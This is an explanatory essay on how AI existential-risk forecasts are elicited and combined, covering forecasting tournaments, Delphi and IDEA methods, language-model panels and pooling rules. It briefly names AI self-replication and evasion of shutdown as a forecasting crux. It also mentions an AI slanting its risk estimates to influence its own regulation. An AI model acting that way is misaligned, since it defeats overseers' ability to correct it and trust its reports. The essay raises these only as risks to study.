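In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study with much more intensive discussion. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. The effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

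At the start, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants said the debate was not what had changed their forecasts. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The continued disagreement also makes it less likely that slow comment threads caused the 2022 stalemate.

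The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the long-term risk. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than theoretical arguments had. The concerned group said they would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such demonstration. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

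Such effects tend to be small because learning the answer to a question brings two people closer, on average, only if they disagreed about what the answer would be. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 0.1%, and both think there is a 50% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. The concerned participant will move to 25% if they do and 15% if they don't. These must average 20%, or she should change her estimate now. For the same reason, the sceptic might move to 0.15% or 0.05%. The gap then becomes 24.85 or 14.95 points, which averages 19.9, the same as before. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so there may be few questions on which they disagree enough to bring them closer.

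Both groups in the collaboration thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

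The two groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave a 40% chance. These forecasts cover a much broader set of outcomes and a much longer period, so two people could agree on them without agreeing about any danger to people alive today.

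The institute traces some of the dispute to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. In the discussion of the results, one reader suggested that the concerned group needs such arguments because anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while sceptics can point to the past. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting records probably isn't good enough. Both points are reasonable. The superforecasters' records should count for something, but they earned them mostly on questions where slow change is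 a good starting assumption, and the dispute is about whether that assumption holds for AI.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament and the collaboration each took place once, but in June 2025 the institute started a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who make forecasts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work at five leading AI companies, a group that AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer questions. The panel has begun to repeat questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the eighth wave repeated a question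 from the first about AI's impact on society by 2040.

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave:

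| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

Even when assuming rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 slightly below 12%, the figure AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave without that assumption. Both use essentially the same threshold for catastrophe. The difference is probably due largely to who counts as an expert, since LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's figure came from 30 volunteers.

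In the same wave, the median expert gave a much higher probability, 62%, to an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's 35%. This death threshold is far lower than a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. The experts most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

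### From two scenarios to one probability

To turn these conditional figures into one overall probability of catastrophe, readers would have to weight each scenario by how likely it is. Suppose, to use invented weights, that slow progress has a probability of 30%, something in between 50%, and rapid progress 20%. Writing *m* for the risk by 2100 in the middle scenario, the total is:

0.3 × 2% + 0.5 × *m* + 0.2 × 10% = 2.6% + 0.5*m*

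The published summary doesn't give a figure for *m* or the experts' own weights. The total is 3.6% if the middle scenario is as safe as the slow one (*m* = 2%) and 7.6% if it is as dangerous as the rapid one (*m* = 10%), so the choice of *m* can more than double the result.

Even with every number available, the calculation would not give the median expert's overall estimate. To see why, take three invented experts and only two scenarios:

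| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Her overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 50% | 3.5% |
| C | 3% | 20% | 90% | 18.3% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% | 3.5% |

Combining the medians of the first three columns gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, but the median of the experts' own overall estimates is 3.5%. The 2% and the 10% come from different experts, and no single expert holds all the views that the calculation combines. Using averages instead gives 6.8%, which still differs from the average overall estimate of 7.9%, because the expert who most expects rapid progress is also the one who considers it most dangerous.

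The solution is to calculate each respondent's overall estimate first and then take the median. The institute did this for another figure, the share of all catastrophic risk this century that comes from AI. The median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

### Whether speed causes the difference

The institute summarises the scenario results as a roughly fivefold increase in risk if AI progresses rapidly. The forecasters were describing two kinds of world that may differ in many ways besides speed, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. Suppose an arms race between states makes AI companies both faster and more careless, and only the carelessness is dangerous. Suppose also that the risk is 10% with a race and 2% without one, and that progress is rapid if and only if there is a race. Forecasters who understood all this would correctly report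 a fivefold difference, but slowing AI down while the companies stayed careless would not reduce the risk.

Optimists and pessimists among the forecasters both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They therefore attribute some of the fivefold difference to speed itself, but the published figures do not show how much. The scenarios also differ in what AI can do in 2030, so part of the difference may reflect the danger of more capable AI, however long it took to build.

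### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute reported in November 2025 that the average expert in LEAP's first wave saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had not asked experts for these probabilities, so the figures only resemble the missing scenario weights.

The "rapid" scenario combines many achievements, from prize-worthy novels to new cancer treatments, and some may arrive without the others, so nobody can measure objectively whether progress has been "rapid". The institute therefore plans to let the panel decide. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% is a forecast of a share of votes and shouldn't be read as a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she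 has a 55% chance of winning.

Two experts can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. One may be sure that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. The other may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect no one to. Both should answer 23%, although the first thinks there is almost no chance that the panel will settle on "rapid".

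After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Using the 23% and 28% as weights for the catastrophe forecasts would repeat the original mistake.

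## Structured elicitation with human experts and with language models

The error over LEAP's 23% was in how the institute described its own question. Experts can also misread a question, defer to senior colleagues, or give ranges that are too narrow, and structured elicitation is meant to reduce these problems. Safety engineers have long used it where accidents are too rare for their risk to be estimated from past counts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

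### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert receives the same briefing and, working alone, writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the numbers and arguments, including the reasons behind unusually high or low answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much. Three rounds typically take three to four months.

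Facilitators remove the names so that nobody defers to the most eminent person in the group. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether such deference would help. In six workshops, 123 specialists in health, ecology and related fields rated their own and one another's expertise, then answered factual questions from their field. Their self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them. But no workshop showed a statistically reliable link between people's standing and the accuracy of their answers. The groups had only 13 to 25 members, so the study could have missed a modest link, but probably not a strong one.

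The feedback between rounds is supposed to clear up misunderstandings and spread information that only some experts have. In all six workshops, the experts' average accuracy improved after they saw and discussed one another's answers. Part of that improvement may come simply from answers moving toward the group's average. Suppose the true value is 50 and two experts answer 30 and 90. Their errors are 20 and 40, and the average of their answers is 60. If both then switch to 60, each has an error of only 10, although the group's average is no better than before. The evidence for feedback would be stronger if the group's combined estimate also improved.

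### IDEA

The IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", provides some of that evidence. It is a variant of Delphi in which experts talk to each other between two private rounds:

1. The organisers recruit a varied group, because they cannot reliably tell in advance who will be accurate.
2. The experts investigate the question, agree on what it means, and give private estimates.
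3. Everyone sees the estimates side by side, without names.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion in which the experts compare evidence and look for different readings of the question.
5. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
6. The organisers combine these estimates mathematically, often as a plain average, though some give more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

For each quantity, the experts give, in order, the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, their best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it when they add a range, so the organisers ask for both extremes first. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier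 research in which the format made people's ranges less overconfident.

Hemming and colleagues also tested the whole protocol on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 quantities that monitoring programmes would soon measure, such as turtle strandings, the commercial catch of coral trout and days of very warm water. When the data came in, they checked how close the best guesses were, how often the ranges contained the true value, and how narrow the ranges were. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. The discussion also helped remove ambiguity from the questions. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that groups using IDEA have also accurately predicted which research findings other scientists could replicate.

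These results are encouraging for questions about AI that resemble the test questions, such as how many cyberattacks of a certain kind will happen next year. They are much weaker evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable, because reef experts, unlike people forecasting extinction, have years of measurements to start from and regularly find out whether they were right.

Organisers using the IDEA protocol do not ask the group to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants used the protocol to rank emerging issues, and the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds to prevent peer pressure from distorting them. Experts who still disagreed after the discussion could therefore say so without social consequences.

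### From three values to a distribution

Analysts need a range as well as a best guess from an expert, so that the risk model's result reflects the expert's uncertainty. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of a criminal group's attempts to write working malware would succeed if the group had a certain AI model. An expert might answer that her best guess is 25%, and that she is 80% confident the share is between 10% and 60%.

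Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), who use IDEA to fill a model of cyberattack risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn such answers into a beta distribution. This is a family of curves that stay between 0 and 100%. Two numbers, α and β, determine the shape, and the peak lies at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). With α = 2 and β = 4, the peak is at 1/4, which matches the expert's best guess. The height of the curve at a success rate *x* is then

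f(*x*) = 20*x*(1 − *x*)³

and the probability that the true rate is higher than *x* is

(1 − *x*)⁴(1 + 4*x*)

This probability is 91.9% at *x* = 0.1 and 8.7% at *x* = 0.6. The curve therefore has 83% of its probability between 10% and 60%, close to the 80% that the expert stated. A computer would try many pairs of α and β and keep the pair that fits best.

The mean of the curve is α/(α + β) = 2/6, or 33%, which is higher than the best guess because the expert's range extends further above that guess than below it. If the group makes 300 attempts, the expected number of successes is 75 using the best guess and 100 using the mean. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the cost of an attack, Murray and colleagues use a related curve, the PERT distribution. Its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the ends of the whole curve, which usually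 lie outside the expert's stated range.

The answer to the fourth question makes a large difference here. If the expert had been only 50% confident in the same range, a flat curve would have fitted that answer, because 10% to 60% is half of the scale, and the mean would have been 50% instead of 33%. The choice of curve also determines probabilities that the expert never gave, such as the 0.7% chance that the curve above assigns to a success rate over 80%. Such extreme values may matter most for catastrophic risks, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the total when rare losses are far larger than typical ones.

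### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the experts themselves agree on a distribution. *Dietary reference values for sodium* describes two rounds. In the first, each expert works out a distribution privately. In the second, the group compares these distributions and the reasons for them, and a facilitator leads a discussion until the group agrees on a single distribution. The European Food Safety Authority recommends at most six to eight experts, because larger groups can hardly hold such a discussion.

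The consensus is supposed to be the judgement of a rational and impartial observer, not an average or a compromise. In *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, the facilitator told seven experts to judge what such an observer would believe after seeing all the evidence and hearing the discussion. This lets experts set aside their first answers without losing an argument. It can also work better than averaging, for example when one expert relied on a measurement that the others show to be faulty. An average of the first-round answers would still count her estimate in full, while an impartial observer would largely ignore it.

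During discussion, a confident speaker may win the others over, or people who have just agreed may become too sure of themselves. The private first round gives everyone a position before the discussion starts. In *Pain score distribution*, a study about elbow surgery, the facilitator also calculated an equal-weight average of the private distributions and kept it from the group. If the agreed distribution had been much narrower than this average without good reason, the facilitator could have stepped in. These precautions are sensible, but the experts in these studies were estimating quantities nobody had measured, so we cannot tell from their answers whether the precautions improve accuracy. Hemming and colleagues also warn against assuming that agreement should be the goal.

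SHELF would be very hard to apply to AI extinction risk because experts disagree so much about it. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two sides' medians were still more than a hundredfold apart after eight weeks of debate. Any single distribution for both groups would have to be extremely wide or have two peaks, and a policymaker would probably learn more from seeing the two positions separately.

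### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent Delphi study on AI risk. It recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and asked about 24 kinds of harm over five years, but not about extinction. The chart of expert estimates that Scribner reproduced comes from this study.

The first round took place in September 2025. In the October and November rounds, the experts saw histograms of the previous round's answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Fifty-eight experts did not complete all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

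For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something intangible on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by late 2030 for four of the highest-rated risks:

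| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five remained above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. This makes it hard to use the estimates with mitigations to give advice about any particular policy.

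Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the overall probability of catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the eighteen separate risks of at least 10%. If 18 independent risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same possible disaster, it would be only 10%. The categories do overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

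The experts may also have been more worried than most. Many volunteered or were recommended by colleagues, and they rated the risks in which they specialised. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that their experts had no track record of accurate forecasting. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about how likely the catastrophic level is. The format may have raised the answers too. Someone with no firm view who has to divide 100 points among five levels may put a few points on each, which could help explain why even the mildest risks got 5%.

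### A million deaths or $100 billion

Saeri and colleagues report figures around 20% for the period to 2030, while LEAP's median expert gave 1% or less. Their different definitions of catastrophic harm would be enough to explain this gap, without any of these biases. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, while LEAP and the 2022 tournament set it at one person in ten.

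The study's financial threshold is much easier to reach than its threshold for deaths. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally severe values a life at $100,000. American regulators use more than $10 million per life when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the study's financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 killed fewer than 2,000 people but did over $100 billion of damage, so it would count as catastrophic on the financial threshold alone.

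Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after trial runs because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Losses may reach even the higher threshold without a single great disaster. If fraud with AI tools costs $20 billion a year, a respondent who adds up five years of losses gets $100 billion. The change also left a gap in the scale, since "severe" financial harm ends at $10 billion. An expert who expected losses of $50 billion had no correct level to choose.

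Each expert gave one set of percentages per risk, covering every type of harm. Suppose one expert sees a 14% chance of losses over $100 billion without mass death, and a 1% chance of a million deaths. Another puts the losses at 1% and the deaths at 14%. Both would answer 15%, so nobody could tell from their answers that the second expects something far worse.

Some of the results suggest that financial or intangible harm accounts for much of the total. The estimates for environmental harm and for inequality and unemployment both stayed above 10% with mitigations in place. AI-driven unemployment seems unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but it could plausibly cost $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The finding supports the claim that these specialists think very costly harm from AI is fairly likely within five years, but not the claim that they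 see a 10% chance of a million deaths.

### Language models on the panel

A study of this kind takes months, and its results start to go out of date as soon as new AI systems appear. A detailed risk model may need hundreds of estimates, and few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to give them. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models in place of experts.

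In Lorenz and Fritz's method, one language model plays all the panellists, using five personas such as a malware reverse engineer and a security compliance officer. Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. Another instance of a language model acts as facilitator and summarises the answers without attributing them. The personas then revise their estimates, and the researchers take the mean or median.

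Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas' accuracy on questions with known answers. They took three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for AI agents in cybersecurity, removed one agent's score at a time, and had the personas estimate it from the other scores and from descriptions of the agents and tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be perfect.

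When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, and most of it returned when they revealed the agents' names. The estimates therefore depend on relevant information. But the fact that one AI agent is newer and stronger than another is quite direct evidence about their scores. A language model has no comparable evidence about the probability that an attacker will use such an agent to cause a disaster.

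They then compared the simulated panels with human ones. Murray and other colleagues had previously asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with AI models of increasing ability. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the first human panel by 5 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. Agreement with experts is therefore a loose standard here, because a simulated panel that closely matches one human panel must differ widely from the other.

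In a study of ransomware, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but diverged on counts, such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of ransom payments were also much too low. The researchers read the personas' written reasoning and found that most had multiplied two figures from the briefing, the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment ($550,000), although the question was about payments by victims who do pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Correcting such an error with human experts would have meant reconvening the panel.

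A third comparison covered sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, simulated and human panels agreed best near known starting values and worst when they had to extrapolate a long way, as estimates of AI catastrophe require.

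The personas added little variety to the answers. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question before feedback and by only 0.5 after. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the results by 3 points or less. A simulated panel of five is therefore more like one adviser answering five times than five separate advisers, and the narrow range of its final answers is a poor guide to its likely error. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round answers and at differences between models instead.

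### The same question to 241 models

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). He asked each model five times, without personas or rounds, and averaged its answers.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) |
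|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are around their mean. A single model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so averaging five answers per model made the models look somewhat more alike than they are. Kauk's reliability figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points for single answers, still only a quarter of the standard deviation among the researchers.

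The conditions differed slightly between models and people. Kauk copied the question word for word but, in the same message, also asked the models for the most likely cause and described four candidates, including AI systems that escape human control. The models chose loss of control 88% of the time. The list of causes may have raised their estimates, since researchers in the 2023 survey also gave higher figures when their question named loss of control.

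More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough indicator of capability, but newer models, which also tend to be more capable, did not give higher estimates than older ones, so it is unclear whether the higher estimates reflect a better assessment of the danger. The newer models' estimates were, however, closer together. Settings that made the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, though the maximum setting raised the upper end of their stated ranges.

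### Why the agreement proves little

Kauk concludes that the language models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learn from much of the same text, including survey results, news reports about them and well-known guesses such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. Companies then adjust the models in similar ways to give balanced and cautious answers. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, forecasters, experts or other researchers. The models' agreement on about 10% is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had investigated AI risk separately.

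The effect of shared sources can be calculated. Call an estimate's distance from what the evidence really supports its error. Suppose *k* estimates have errors of the same typical size σ, and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error, meaning its typical size squared, is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

If the models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging 241 estimates reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/241. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, averaging reduces the variance only to 0.801σ², about the same as averaging 1.25 independent estimates. Adding a thousand more models would barely reduce it further.

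The spread of the answers also does not show how large the shared error is. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation between models is σ√(1 − ρ). The observed 4.6 points would fit a typical error of 10 points if ρ were 0.8, and of 21 points if it were 0.95. For example, if worried people write more about AI extinction than unworried people do, the models may all have learned the same exaggeration and would still agree closely. Human experts also read the same arguments and share some errors, but their answers at least show how much experts disagree, which the models' answers do not.

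Using simulated experts to estimate AI risk also means relying on the technology under investigation, a problem that Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 specialists. A more capable system might recognise that its answers will influence how people regulate it, and slant them accordingly. Jackson and colleagues do not want to rule the method out, since human experts are scarce, but they call for human oversight and more validation. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' figure changes with the language and wording of the question, or when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

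Language models may spread the 10% figure further. A researcher who asks three chatbots about extinction will probably get similar figures from all of them and may take the agreement as confirmation. If she then enters 10% in the next survey and the organisers publish the results, later models will be trained on her answer too.

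## Pooling many judgements into one figure

Answers from researchers, superforecasters or language models can be combined into one figure by taking the median or the mean. The answers to AI Impacts' general question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Forecasters also use the geometric mean of odds, which is often lower than both.

### Three rules

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean of *n* forecasts is

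(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*)/*n*

which here is 86.1%/5, or 17.2%. The median is the middle forecast, 5%. (With an even number of forecasts, it is the mean of the middle two.)

The third rule starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

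*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*), pooled probability = *G*/(1 + *G*)

The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.0000002. The fifth root of that gives pooled odds of 0.0457, which is a probability of 4.4%.

The rules differ most in how they treat answers close to zero. If the least worried forecaster lowers her answer, this happens:

| Her forecast | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
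|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 0% | 17.2% | 5% | 0% |

Under the third rule, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure 0%, whatever the other four people think. A single 100% makes it 100%, and if the group includes both, the formula gives no result. This matters in practice because some AI researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%. An analyst could replace each zero with a small number, but the table shows that using one in a million instead of one in a thousand would cut the pooled figure to a quarter of its value.

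### Reasons for disagreement

The best rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. The mean is right if exactly one forecaster has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. In that case, the most worried forecaster should account for 12 of the 17.2 points, because there is a one-in-five chance that she is right. The median makes more sense if the extreme answers are mostly typing errors, misreadings or exaggerations. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the forecasters are all trying to judge the same evidence and their odds are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

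Some analysts choose a pooling method based on the type of quantity. For their simulated panels, Lorenz and Fritz took the mean of single values such as probabilities and the median of skewed quantities. When panellists gave full ranges, Lorenz and Fritz averaged the distributions with equal weights.

When new evidence arrives, the mean depends on whether the forecasts are updated before or after they are pooled, even if the forecasters agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose all five forecasters agree that a new finding triples the odds of catastrophe. If each of them updates and the analyst then takes the mean, the result is 28.3%. If the analyst takes the mean first and then triples its odds, the result is 38.4%. The geometric mean of odds gives 12.1% in either order.

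But the geometric mean of odds can give a badly wrong total when a question is split into parts. Suppose two experts both put the risk of extinction from AI at 10.1%. One gives 10% to loss of control and 0.1% to misuse, and the other gives the reverse. Pooling their odds gives about 1.04% for each route, or 2.1% in total. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% for each route, which adds up to the 10.1% both experts gave. Analysts who add up several routes should therefore be wary of pooling each one geometrically.

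On several hundred settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds scored slightly better than the median, and the median slightly better than the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the pooling rule. But most of those questions were about ordinary events, and the rules give similar results when most forecasts lie between 10% and 90%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often far below 10%, so the choice of rule matters more for them, but there is less evidence about which rule is best.

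### Extremizing

Some forecasting teams then extremize the pooled forecast, which usually means pushing it away from 50%. They raise the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1. A pooled forecast of 80% has odds of 4. With *d* = 2, the odds become 16 and the forecast rises to 94%, while the 4.4% above would fall to 0.2%.

An example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows why extremizing can help. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should now put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3, but anyone who knew about both flips would say 3/4. The average of the two forecasts is only 2/3, which is too close to the starting point of 1/2, because averaging ignores the fact that the experts have separate evidence. If both had watched the same flip, 2/3 would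 be correct and there would be no reason to extremize.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) generalises this: the less the forecasters' information overlaps, the further the pooled forecast should move from the plain average. For people who work closely together, the plain average is about right. AI risk experts are probably closer to that case, because many have read the same arguments and the organisers of tournaments and Delphi studies have them share their reasons. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side could explain the other's case and still rejected it, so their disagreement can't have come mainly from facts that only one side knew.

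Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that a pooled forecast should move away from the prior, which is the probability the forecasters would have given before seeing their own evidence. For the coin this was 50%, but for AI catastrophe nobody knows what it should be. If the prior is 50%, the pooled 4.4% shows that the evidence was reassuring, and extremizing with *d* = 2 lowers it to 0.2%. If the prior is 1%, the same 4.4% shows that the evidence was worrying, and extremizing raises it to 17% when all odds are measured relative to the prior. Extremizing has improved accuracy in practice, but analysts can learn how far to push only from questions that have been settled, and they should not yet use it to estimate the risk of extinction.

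### Cooke's classical model

So far every forecaster has had equal weight. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 that analysts should instead test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Their method, now known as the classical model, is mainly for estimating uncertain quantities, such as the cost of an accident.

The analyst mixes the real questions with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon find out. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, the true answers will fall into the bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

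The calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. With *N* seed questions, *s* for the share of true answers in a bin and *p* for the expected share, the analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

*T* is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance, so it runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

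The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst compares the expert's distribution with a flat one that covers all the experts' answers and a little more. An expert whose distribution is as flat as that scores zero, since she has ruled nothing out. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are two invented experts who answered ten seed questions:

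| | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 3 | 0.0054 |

B's ranges are much narrower, but the true value fell outside six of the ten. A gets 99.4% of the weight and B 0.6%. This is typical, because information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more.

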